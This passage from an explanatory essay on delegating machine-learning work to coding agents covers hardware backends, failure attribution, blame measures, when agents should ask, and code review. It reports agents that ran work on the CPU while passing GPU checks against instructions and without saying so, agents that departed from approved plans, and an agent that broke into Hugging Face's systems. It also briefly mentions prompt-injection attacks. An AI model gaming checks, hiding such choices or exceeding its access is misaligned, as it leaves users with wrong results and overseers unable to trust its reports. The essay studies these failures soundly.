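A different backend can also improve results. Sun and colleagues ran another LoRA+ experiment, this time with the language model GPT-2, on the NVIDIA GPU and on one TPU chip. On the TPU, they used both the PyTorch/XLA backend and its successor, TorchTPU, which by default runs operations immediately instead of recording them first.

| | NVIDIA GPU | PyTorch/XLA | TorchTPU |
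|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3.68 hours | 2.44 hours | 1.98 hours |
| Accuracy on the main test set | 81.39% | 81.80% | 81.23% |

TorchTPU was 1.86 times as fast as the GPU. A run cost 25% less on the TPU ($2.37) than on the GPU ($3.14), even though the TPU costs 41% more per hour. The agent also had less to change and left the original files untouched.

TorchTPU nevertheless failed L3, because its accuracy was 0.16 percentage points below the GPU's. On a second test set it was slightly ahead, at 82.70% against 82.66%. A gap this small in a single run is weak evidence of a fault. The two TPU runs also used different versions of PyTorch, so the backend may not explain the difference between them. An agent that chose TorchTPU without being asked might have helped its user, but the user would still have had to decide whether 0.16 points mattered.

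### Right answers from the wrong processor

The agents in *PARACODEX* (Kaplan, Bitan and colleagues, 2026) chose the processor themselves, but against their instructions. ParaCodex, which is built on OpenAI's Codex, rewrites CPU programs to run on a GPU. It uses OpenMP, a set of annotations that tell a compiler which loops to run in parallel and where. A separate check compares the new program's output with the original's.

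In tests of ParaCodex on 36 programs, the new versions of two, pathfinder and particlefilter, contained the GPU annotations, compiled and passed the correctness check, but did their main computation on the CPU and gave the GPU only a trivial task. An ordinary Codex agent without ParaCodex's extra steps did the same with pathfinder.

Kaplan and colleagues found these cases by reading the code alongside a profiler's record of what had run on the GPU. They were right to exclude both from their performance results, because they scored programs by time spent on the GPU, and a program that does almost nothing there scores very well.

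Judging from its transcripts, the agent seems to have expected that copying the data to the GPU would take more time than the GPU would save. It may have been right. The ordinary Codex agent's prompt included requests for both a GPU version and good performance, which conflict if the CPU is faster. Wang and Zhang found a similar conflict among the reasons agents gave for departing from a requirement. Still, the person who asked for a GPU program didn't get one, and the agent should have told them so.

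Neither this experiment nor the TPU study covers the researcher's situation, in which nobody had mentioned hardware. But the ParaCodex cases show that an agent can override an explicit request for a GPU and still pass its tests, and a user who doesn't specify hardware has even less protection.

### Checking the hardware and the result

A delegator who cares about both the device and the figure needs to check both. The two ParaCodex programs would pass a correctness test because their output was right, and the four-chip run would pass a hardware check because it did use the TPU.

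For MPS, the simplest hardware check is to leave the CPU fallback setting off, so that a missing operation stops the script. PyTorch/XLA records how often a program falls back to the CPU and how often it compiles. For GPU programs, Kaplan and colleagues propose minimum GPU activity, such as more than ten tasks launched on the GPU, more than 1 MB of GPU memory in use, or more than half the running time spent on the GPU. In preliminary tests, requirements for memory and task launches made the agent use the GPU for the pathfinder program, but the particlefilter program would have needed a different algorithm.

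The half-the-time rule would be too strict elsewhere. In the GPT-2 experiment, PyTorch/XLA kept the TPU busy for only 11% of the training time, yet the run was faster than the GPU run and passed L3. Seven of the nine completed TPU runs in the main study kept the chip busy less than 25% of the time. Low utilization is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the work ran off the chip.

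Checking the result requires something to compare it with, and research code rarely comes with tests. Only seven of the 148 projects that Sun and colleagues collected had tests written by their authors. In the main study, the agent therefore trained each model briefly on both chips and waited for a human decision if the results differed too much, for example by more than 5% in loss. This rule stopped the work seven times, and six of those were false alarms. One project triggered it because the loss was 7.15% lower on the TPU than on the GPU, which is an improvement.

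Only the alarm from CoFi was correct. Its losses were 13% and 24% too high, which the agent traced to the outdated parameters and to a function that gave noticeably different values on the TPU for extreme inputs. Six unnecessary interruptions may be acceptable if they help catch such an error, at least when it would otherwise lead to a wrong figure in a paper.

The researcher could have made a similar comparison on her laptop by training for a few hundred steps through MPS and again on the CPU. A small error might not show up so early, but the four-chip error was visible at step 500 of 36,816, when accuracy was 54.3% on four chips and 73.1% on the GPU. The agent's instructions for that run did not require it to compare the two.

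## Finding which decision caused the error

When the laboratory learns of the reader's higher accuracy, nobody there knows that MPS is involved. The laboratory has to run experiments to find out why its figure was wrong, then search the project's records to find out who decided to use MPS.

### Repeating the error and changing only the backend

The laboratory first runs the original script again on the laptop, with the same versions of PyTorch and macOS, to see whether the low accuracy recurs. It should do this several times, because the random numbers used in training make the accuracy vary a little from run to run.

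The reader's figure doesn't yet show that MPS caused the error, because the reader may also have used another version of PyTorch or a slightly different copy of the photographs. A fairer comparison uses the same laptop, data, software versions and seed (the number that starts the random number generator), and changes only the device, from `mps` to `cpu`. Even then, a CPU and a GPU can draw different random numbers from the same seed, so it is safer to create the model's starting weights and the order of the photographs once, save them and load them in both runs.

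Two runs may differ in more than the chip they use, and the second difference is easy to overlook. CoFi trains a small model with the help of a larger "teacher". In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, its loss on the TPU differed by 5.3% from its loss on the GPU, but the two runs had used separately trained teachers. With the same teacher, the gap fell to 0.29%. In another project, LM-Steer, the share of generated texts with a positive tone differed by 2.8% between the chips. This was also a false alarm, because the program picks words at random and the probabilities behind those picks matched on both chips.

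If the accuracy rises by three points on the CPU, the backend affected the accuracy. The laboratory can then narrow down which operation is faulty by moving one operation at a time to the CPU.

### What each record can prove

Next, the laboratory needs to find where MPS entered the project. Most software projects keep their history in Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit with a date, a message and an author name. The laboratory can search for the commit that added the line selecting the device, then use its date to find the right session log and the step where the agent wrote the line. If the agent used PyTorch's automatic rule, the commit won't contain the word "mps", and the laboratory will need the program's output or a record of the machine to show that the program used MPS. If the agent used Hugging Face's Trainer, there may be no line selecting the device.

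The laboratory reads backwards from that step to establish what the agent knew about the task. The relevant records include the researcher's messages, the project's instruction file as it stood that day, and any summary that replaced earlier parts of the conversation. The laboratory then reads forwards to see whether and when the agent disclosed the choice. If the agent mentioned MPS before training, the researcher could have stopped the run. If it mentioned MPS only in its final report, she could still have withheld the paper. A device name in a command's output is much weaker disclosure, because she would have had to open the output to see it.

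| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commit history | Which lines changed, when, and under whose name | Who decided on the change, and why |
| Authorship tag, such as a line naming the agent as co-author | That somebody or some tool declared the agent's involvement | Which lines the agent wrote, and whether a human asked for them |
| Session log | The instructions in the session and the agent's visible messages and actions | Hidden reasoning, conversations elsewhere, and whether the user read the messages |
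| Decision record | The choice, the alternatives and the reasons that somebody wrote down | Whether those were the real reasons |

A commit under a person's name does not show who made the decision. Git takes the name from settings on the machine, so an agent working on the researcher's laptop may commit under her name. A tag naming the agent can also mislead if she dictated the change. A missing tag is weak evidence that no agent was involved, since people can switch tags off or delete them.

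The session log is usually the best evidence of who decided, but it is incomplete. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many commercial models do not expose their reasoning. The real mistake may occur in that hidden reasoning and only become visible several steps later.

A decision record is a short note, often a text file stored with the code, that describes a technical decision, its alternatives and the reasons for it. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports discussions about AI tools with 22 software practitioners and academics at a conference. Several participants had AI draft these records, but the group thought that humans should make the decisions. The records also help later agents, which otherwise start each session without knowing what was decided before. One participant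 said that agents "have a memory of a one-day fly". A note such as "Train on the CPU, because MPS gave lower accuracy in March" could stop the next agent from repeating the error.

If the agent drafts the record after making the choice and a human approves it at a glance, the record is little better than an explanation from the agent. Van Heesch and colleagues call such routine consent "fly-by approval". Their evidence is one 90-minute discussion, so we can't tell from it how common the habit is.

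Records are more useful when they are written before the outcome is known. Sun and colleagues had their agent predict, before each attempt to run a program, how far it would get. It got less far than predicted in 40 of 57 attempts. An account written afterwards could easily have left out these overestimates. The researcher's agent could likewise have recorded which device it chose and why before training began, when it had no result to justify.

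### Asking the agent why it did it

The simplest way to investigate is to ask the agent why it chose MPS. It will probably give a fluent answer, but the model writes that answer afterward, based on the text in its context. If that text contains no reason for the choice, the model can still produce one, and the researcher has nothing to check it against.

Sun and colleagues found that the agent's diagnoses sometimes obscured the cause of a failure. It labelled most failures "device" (24), "numerics" (8) or "other" (7), and none of these labels distinguished repeated compilation or problems already in the original code. An engineer who trusted the label "device" might have looked for an unsupported operation when the program was in fact recompiling at every step. The agent was also wrong about why accuracy fell on four chips.

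The agent was more reliable when it reported measured results. In the nine migrations that finished, it never claimed more success than the researchers found. So it makes sense to believe an agent's explanation only as far as its measurements support it. The study dealt with why programs failed and didn't test whether an agent can explain why it made a choice, which is harder to check.

One way to check what caused a choice is to run the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a transcript alone can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. Suppose the agent says it chose MPS because it had read PyTorch's tutorial. The laboratory would restore the session to the moment before the choice, remove only the tutorial from the conversation, and let the agent continue. Since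 agents vary from run to run, it would compare perhaps ten runs with the tutorial and ten without. If the agent picks MPS equally often in both sets, its explanation looks doubtful.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example of how a transcript can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful ones reached the agent through a response from an online service. But 84.6% of all the tasks delivered the attack that way, so the figure does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks in service responses.

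Restoring an agent's session exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, restored each state several times, and compared the continuations with the original run. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Each copy had the right seed but restarted the random sequence from the beginning, while the original run was already partway through it. When the researchers also restored the position in the sequence, all 24 matched the original.

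The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final score was the same in every case. If a model runs on its maker's servers, exact replay may be impossible, so the laboratory would have to compare how often each choice occurs.

### Automated failure attribution

Reading a long log by hand is slow. Raj and colleagues describe the investigation of a 2026 incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and they found evidence on repeated passes that they had missed before. Automated failure attribution uses a program, usually another language model, to read the log and identify the step where things went wrong.

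*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a "decisive error", and much later work uses its definition. A mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run would succeed when that mistake is replaced with a correct action, the earlier steps are kept, and the later ones are adjusted so that they are correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts.

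In the example, this would be the step where the agent wrote the line that selected MPS, but only if such an ordinary choice counts as a mistake. The definition also covers only the agents' steps, so it can't identify the researcher who left the choice of hardware open or the developer who wrote the faulty operation. Raj and colleagues use a broader scheme that can assign a fault to the model, the harness, the environment or the test that graded the result. The fault in MPS would probably belong to the environment, but the scheme has no category for the delegator.

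Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and people designed one by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step.

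Scores had risen considerably by 2026. *FALAT* (2026) presents a method that follows the dependencies between steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that removes unlikely steps before a language model judges the rest. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use a model's internal activity to score each step. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 long failed runs. The decisive error in these runs came a median of 48 steps before the end.

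| Source | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When (2025) | Both kinds of system | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* | Algorithm-generated systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Hand-crafted systems | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution* | Two subsets combined | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Who&When, algorithm-generated | – | 47.6% |
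| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Who&When, hand-crafted | – | 34.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, LongRCA Bench | Long runs | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The rows in the table are not strictly comparable, because the methods used different models and test sets. Some of the test sets were small. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of the 58 hand-crafted runs, so 34.5% means about ten correct answers out of 29. The best overall method identified the wrong step half the time.

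The score for naming the agent is also less informative than it looks. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) leaves it out, partly because a method can score well by guessing whichever agent appears most often. When a single coding agent did all the work, as on the researcher's laptop, the agent is already known and only the step score matters. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method may get a better step score because of where the labelled steps usually appear in a log, so it compares each method with a guess based on position alone.

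The original mistake is hard to find partly because later steps often look worse. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover. A judge that scores each step separately may pick one of the failed recovery attempts as the error. In the 1,184 failed coding-agent runs analysed in *Failure as a Process* (2026), the median decisive error came at step 7, but the first visible sign of failure came at around step 16. The researcher's run never produced a visible sign of failure.

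Most of these benchmarks also involve general tasks rather than programming. *TrajAudit* (2026) argues that Who&When understates the difficulty of diagnosing coding agents, whose logs have many more steps and more tool output. Its method uses the output of failed tests to guide the search. The researcher had no failed test, so her laboratory would first have to write a test, such as a check that MPS and the CPU give the same accuracy.

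Anyone using an agent to search a long log should direct it to evidence it hasn't read. Raj and colleagues tested this on 50 failed runs of Claude Code, whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). Claude Opus 4.8 first scored 0.471 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong labels. After three more requests to challenge its answer and look at unread evidence, it scored 0.608. When the researchers only asked it to reconsider, it scored 0.479. On Who&When's much shorter logs, further requests lowered the scores, probably because the model had already read everything and changed its answers only because it was challenged.

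These tools help a laboratory choose which steps to examine first. With error rates this high, the laboratory should confirm the suspected step by changing it and rerunning the program before blaming anyone.

### When several decisions caused the error

Looking for one decisive step is misleading when an error has several causes. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports a manual review of 263 failures. Each failure gets a main label for the earliest mistake the evidence supports, and further labels for any separate problems in testing or repair.

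Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to put numbers on several causes. Their degree of responsibility depends on how close a cause came to being decisive:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A cause's responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing that cause would prevent the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6.

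In the researcher's case, the agent's choice, the faulty operation and the missing instruction were each decisive, so each gets a responsibility of 1. These numbers don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't percentage shares of the fault.

Suppose the script also had a second fault, such as loading an outdated copy of the model, which was enough on its own to make the accuracy wrong. If the laboratory only switched from MPS to the CPU, the accuracy would stay wrong, and somebody might conclude that MPS had not contributed to the error. Fixing only the loading could mislead them in the same way. Fixing either fault corrects the accuracy only once the other is fixed, so k is 1 and each fault has a responsibility of 1/2. A laboratory that has corrected one suspected fault without success should therefore keep that correction in place while it tests the next.

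This measure also seems to fit how people judge such cases. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation, reports experiments in which the measure predicted people's judgments about members of a group better than a simple test of whether one change would have altered the result.

Responsibility in this sense ignores what anyone knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes that knowledge into account by averaging responsibility over the situations a party considered possible. Suppose the researcher thought there was a 0.1 chance that leaving out the hardware would be decisive, and otherwise expected it to make no difference. Her degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If she also saw a 0.2 chance that it would be one of two faults, each enough to cause the error, her degree of blame rises by 0.2 × 1/2 to 0.2. It would be much higher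 for a library developer who had already received a convincing report of the fault. For the agent, the calculation is hard even to start, because its later explanation is poor evidence of what it considered possible.

Both measures leave out some facts that matter when judging blame. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal, since people are more inclined to call an unusual event a cause. Under that definition, an operation that silently returns wrong numbers may be a better candidate for the cause than the ordinary decision to train on an available GPU.

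The measures also don't account for duties. Suppose the researcher and a student who glanced at the draft both saw a 0.1 chance that their silence about hardware would be decisive. Both score 0.1, although only the researcher had put her name to the figure. If she had never thought about hardware, her score would be 0. To avoid rewarding ignorance, the measures would have to use the chances she should have considered, which requires judging what she had a duty to check.

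## When an agent should ask, and what approval covers

The laboratory could have avoided its investigation if the agent had asked the researcher before training whether to use the Apple GPU or the CPU. But the script contained many other choices, and an agent that asked about all of them would save nobody any work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between interrupting the developer with a question and continuing on an assumption that, if wrong, can create work to fix later.

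### A rule for asking

With numbers attached, the trade-off becomes a simple rule. The agent should ask when

chance of rejection × cost of late discovery > cost of the interruption

The chance of rejection is the probability that the person would turn down the agent's default if she knew about it. The burden of late discovery is the extra work she faces if she finds out after she or the agent has built on that default.

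Suppose there is a 5% chance that the researcher would reject MPS, and that finding out after publication would mean 40 hours of retraining, rewriting and correspondence with the journal. The expected time lost by not asking is 0.05 × 40 = 2 hours. Answering a question takes her about two minutes, so the agent should ask.

Now suppose the agent has to name the variable that holds the accuracy. There is a 30% chance that she would prefer another name, but changing it takes one minute. Without asking, the expected time spent renaming is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, so a two-minute question isn't worth it. Even if she were certain to reject the name, asking would take longer than renaming.

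She is six times as likely to object to the name as to the backend, but the agent should ask her only about the backend. If it asked about whatever it was least sure of, it would ask about the name instead of MPS.

The delay from an interruption can also vary. If the researcher has gone home and won't answer for ten hours, waiting would lose more time than the two hours at stake, so under the rule the agent should go ahead. It can still name the device at the top of its report. She then learns of the choice before she publishes, and changing it would take another training run instead of 40 hours. This works because a training run is easy to repeat, and it would be a bad policy for an agent about to delete the photographs.

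The time spent on questions also adds up. If thirty choices each barely justify a question, asking about them one at a time takes an hour. A single message listing the few that matter most would take much less time, and the researcher would be more likely to read it carefully.

### Why the agent may misjudge the chance of rejection

Asking is worthwhile when the chance of rejection is greater than the time the interruption takes divided by the time lost if the problem is discovered late. For the backend, that threshold is 2 minutes out of 2,400, or 1 in 1,200. An agent that guesses 1% instead of 5% would still correctly decide to ask. It would wrongly skip the question only if its guess were below 1 in 1,200.

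An agent can easily fail to notice that there is a choice. If it copies the device line from PyTorch's tutorial, it has no reason to estimate whether the researcher would approve, because the line looks like part of the standard way to write a training script. The line is popular because it suits many programs, but that is weak evidence that the researcher, who needs a figure for a paper, would accept the device it selects.

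The agent may also lack the facts that would raise its estimate. For example, the researcher might reject MPS at once because another student in the laboratory had trouble with it in March, but if nobody wrote that down, the agent would not find it in the project.

Another difficulty is that the model estimating the chance of rejection is usually the one that picked the default. One of Wang and Zhang's agents called its weaker option "likely acceptable", in effect estimating a low chance of rejection without any evidence from the user.

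The agent can also misjudge the harm of late discovery. If it expects a bad backend to crash, it will assume she would find out within minutes, but the 40 hours arise only because the failure is silent.

### What the makers want agents to do

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a numerical rule for when to ask in its published documents on how its models should behave. In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) separates the risk of misunderstanding a task from the risk of understanding it but carrying it out badly. The model should avoid misunderstandings by working out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and by asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should also guard against bad execution, including by limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty.

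Training through MPS depends on such an assumption. That is fine if the researcher wants a quick look at the model, but risky if the figure will go into a paper. On this reading, the agent should have asked what the figure was for, or at least reported that it had not checked the result on another device. But "as appropriate" leaves the decision to the model, which could misjudge it as easily as before.

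OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, leans more towards acting. When a model works as an agent, the company expects it to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. An agent could follow that and still use MPS without mentioning it, since a training run on a laptop affects nothing outside the laptop. The harm came later, when the researcher copied a number into a paper, and it isn't obvious that this counts as a side effect.

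Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values and behaviour it intends for its model, which Anthropic also uses in training. An unofficial *Glossary* of the document defines "background desiderata" as standards and preferences that an answer should meet although the user hasn't stated them and might not mention them. A good example is the researcher's wish for a figure that doesn't depend on her laptop's chip, which she would probably never have thought to write down.

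Anthropic also says in its overview of the constitution that Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. An agent could satisfy the user's unstated preference by training on the CPU without telling her, but to let her decide, it would have to tell her about the choice. Guessing could also go wrong if the CPU takes all night and she only wanted a rough figure.

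Planning modes, such as the one in Claude Code, are one way to put these aims into practice. They bring up the agent's choices early, when they are still easy to change. If the plan includes "train through MPS", the researcher can change it in a minute. But a plan contains only what the agent considered worth including. "Train the classifier and report its accuracy" would accurately describe what the agent did, and she could approve it without learning anything about the hardware.

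### Whether agents ask enough

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents question a client before they build something. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid the freelancer at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. A second language model, given the complete requirements, plays the client and answers the agent's questions. A third model checks each answer before the agent sees it.

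Once the coding agent decides it has asked enough questions, the experiment splits into two separate runs. In one, the agent builds the software without further help and passes only if the program meets every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wanted, so Li and colleagues can tell whether it understood the requirements. Keeping the runs separate prevents those questions from giving the agent hints while it builds.

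Of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 67% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63%. GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 39%. Two human reviewers checked the tasks and tests, but Astra had helped write them, so its narrow lead over Opus deserves some caution.

For two of the weaker models, the team varied what the agent could learn from the client:

| Information from the client | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
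|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions asked during coding as well | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements at the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking helped a great deal, but the agents stopped too early. They could ask as many questions as they wanted, yet by the time they finished, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Part of the gap arose because the client had instructions to answer focused questions and refuse a general request for everything. Some of the missing details were also in the project files. Still, both models did far better when they had the complete requirements, so the unasked questions mattered.

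A full answer didn't guarantee understanding either. The nine models later gave wrong answers on between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

The large advantage of asking before coding is a reason to use planning modes. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that keep asking during the work may confuse old assumptions with new answers, though they did not test this explanation. But a delegator can't move every question to the start, because some choices, such as the order of averaging and clipping in the LoRA+ experiment, arise only during the work.

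SWE-Clar is limited as evidence about backend choices. It instructed the agents to ask about missing agreements, so it doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted. It also let them decide the program's internal workings and, for the coding run, instructed them to choose something reasonable wherever the client hadn't specified a detail. An agent could therefore pass every task without mentioning the hardware.

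### Complaints about too few questions and too many

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied people's complaints about agents in ordinary use. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions, in 4,367 posts, of an agent handling a task in a way the user did not expect, and sorted them into 23 categories. They left out plain failures of ability.

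Two of the complaint categories concern whether the agent should have asked. In 276 descriptions (4.2%), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 81 (1.2%), it asked for permission or input when it should have carried on. Users complained about a missing question more than three times as often as about an unnecessary one.

This ratio doesn't reflect how often the two mistakes happen in practice, because a person whose agent has rewritten half a project is more likely to post about it than one who was asked for an unnecessary approval. Mittal and colleagues also showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had encountered. Ranking the 23 categories by how many of these users had encountered them produced an order unrelated to the ranking on Reddit.

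The same users rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They gave unnecessary questions an average severity of 1.93 out of 5, among the lowest scores, and rated acting without asking as relatively serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the exact scores mean little. But the pattern fits the rule for asking, since an unnecessary question is a small problem that the user sees immediately, while the harm from failing to ask may appear months later.

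The choice of MPS might not belong in the category of acting without asking, because it was easy to undo and didn't look consequential when the agent made it. A user who had approved a plan to train on the CPU would have had a clearer complaint. That kind of complaint is also more common, with 763 descriptions (11.5%) concerning agents that departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved. One user described approving plans and then finding that the agent had quietly done something else. Another spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept adding unnecessary parts, including a new email service where one already existed.

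With a planning mode, the delegator therefore has to read the plan and later compare the result with it. Mittal and colleagues suggest that interfaces could offer a "dry run", a preview of the whole workflow that users can correct before anything happens. They also suggest that interfaces could afterwards supply evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. They did not test either idea.

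### Permission to act and acceptance of a choice

Suppose the researcher uses Claude Code in manual mode. The agent asks to run `python train.py`, and she allows it. She has agreed to let the program run on her laptop. The request doesn't show which device the program will use, so she hasn't agreed to MPS, even though the session log contains her "yes" directly before the training run.

Reviewing the code is a different check, and it can miss things that the permission request shows. The setting that allows CPU fallback is an example. An agent can put it in the command:

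`PYTORCH_ENABLE_MPS_FALLBACK=1 python train.py`

The setting then applies to that run but isn't in the script, so a colleague who reads the code won't find it. The researcher could have seen it when the agent asked for permission.

The default is usually in the code but easy to miss. Reviewers mostly work from a diff, which shows the lines a change adds or removes. If the agent adds 600 lines across nine files, a single line may select the device, and it will look like the line in the tutorial. With Hugging Face's Trainer, no such line exists, so the reviewer would have to notice its absence.

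The researcher can accept MPS only if she sees that there is a choice and understands what could depend on it. If the agent asks "Proceed with MPS acceleration?", she will barely see a choice and won't understand what could depend on it, because the question sounds like an offer to make the program faster. A better question would be: "I can train on the Apple GPU in 20 minutes or on the CPU in three hours. Faults in the GPU software have sometimes changed results without an error. Is this figure for publication?" This takes longer to read, but it would let her make an informed choice.

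Approval also applies only to the purpose it was given for. If she agrees to MPS for a quick trial and the agent keeps it for the final figure, her approval doesn't cover that use. Wu and colleagues note that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. That may be reasonable for permission to run a script, but a technical choice that suits one run can be wrong for the next.

The case is harder when the delegator writes "use whatever hardware you think best". She has handed over the decision, so she can't easily complain that the agent made it. But she still doesn't know what it decided, and she hasn't accepted a wrong figure. Under an instruction like this, the agent has less need to ask first and more need to report its choice afterwards.

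### How developers approve what agents do

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited them through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Their questions included how carefully developers review an agent's code and how often they approve seven types of action without close review, such as reading sensitive files, going online or running destructive commands.

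Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs did look more closely at four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check.

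In the survey, 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. But the survey took place at one time, and other differences between the groups may explain the result, so it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

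The answers about reviewing code are closer to the researcher's case. Of the developers, 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, as a line that selects the available accelerator does. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. An approval in the project's history may therefore come from somebody who never understood the choice, which leaves open how much blame that person deserves.

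Developers also want agents to ask about more than dangerous commands. 65% wanted the agent to check before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. A permission system that screens only for dangerous actions will miss most of what these developers wanted to correct.

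All of this rests on what people said about themselves, and approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be sensible. The survey also didn't ask about technical choices such as backends. And it doesn't explain why people approve actions as they do. Wu and colleagues list four hypotheses for others to test:

- A preview of what an action will change leads to closer review and better decisions, and not only to more confidence.
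- Developers who watch the agent and interrupt when needed look less closely at its requests.
- Developers look less closely as the number of requests in a session grows.
- Demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand, rather than the other way round.

If the hypothesis about the number of requests is right, the rule for asking needs a correction, because each trivial question would reduce the attention the researcher gives to the question about MPS, in addition to taking two minutes.

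### Whether a person still needs to read the code

If developers can't keep up with the code, one option is to stop asking them to read it. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. The paper relies on earlier research and presents no new experiment.

Code review is meant to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge within a team and keep everyone aware of how the program is changing. Monperrus claims that agents can now do all of this more cheaply. They can read the whole file, its tests and its history, while a person reads only the diff, and they can fix a problem and rerun the tests instead of leaving a comment. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code.

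Monperrus argues most forcefully against the common compromise in which an agent writes the code and a person reviews it. Monperrus thinks this only appears safe. Real scrutiny would take too long, so the reviewer approves code that looks right and passes the tests. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and reviews become more superficial. Monperrus proposes instead that an independent agent review the code and call a person when it is uncertain or when the change crosses a set threshold of risk.

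Wu and colleagues' survey gives this some support. Half of respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce. But 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of it, so it would be an exaggeration to call human review a formality everywhere. Only 12% relied on another AI tool to review the code, so most had little experience with AI review.

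The evidence that agents can take over is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Much of it comes from a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in open-source programs. Success there shows that an agent can write code that passes tests, which is a different skill from noticing the assumptions behind a change. Monperrus also cites research in which automated review comments were about as good as human ones. In other research he cites, human reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements and rarely found deep errors. These findings weaken the case for human review, but they also mean that matching it is a modest achievement. The paper also calls agent reviews "deterministic", although agents can give different answers to the same request.

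Monperrus answers several objections. A language model may silently approve code that a human reviewer would question, so he says a team should use several independent agents and allow them to say that they don't know. An agent may also overlook the kinds of error it tends to write, and for security he recommends specialised models. He admits that there is no complete defence against malicious instructions hidden in the code under review. Another objection is that only people can judge a program's overall design. Monperrus replies that design documents and separate architecture reviews are a better place for that judgement than the inspection of each change.

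An agent reviewing code can miss the same problems it tends to write, and this applies to the choice of backend too. Several reviewing agents may have learned from the same tutorials, in which case each would treat the line that selects MPS as normal, and their agreement would add little assurance.

Human review didn't help in the example either, since the researcher's colleague read the script and asked for no changes. An agent told to list every choice the request left open might well have listed the device. It could also have trained the model again on the CPU and found the three-point difference, which nobody could have found by reading the script.

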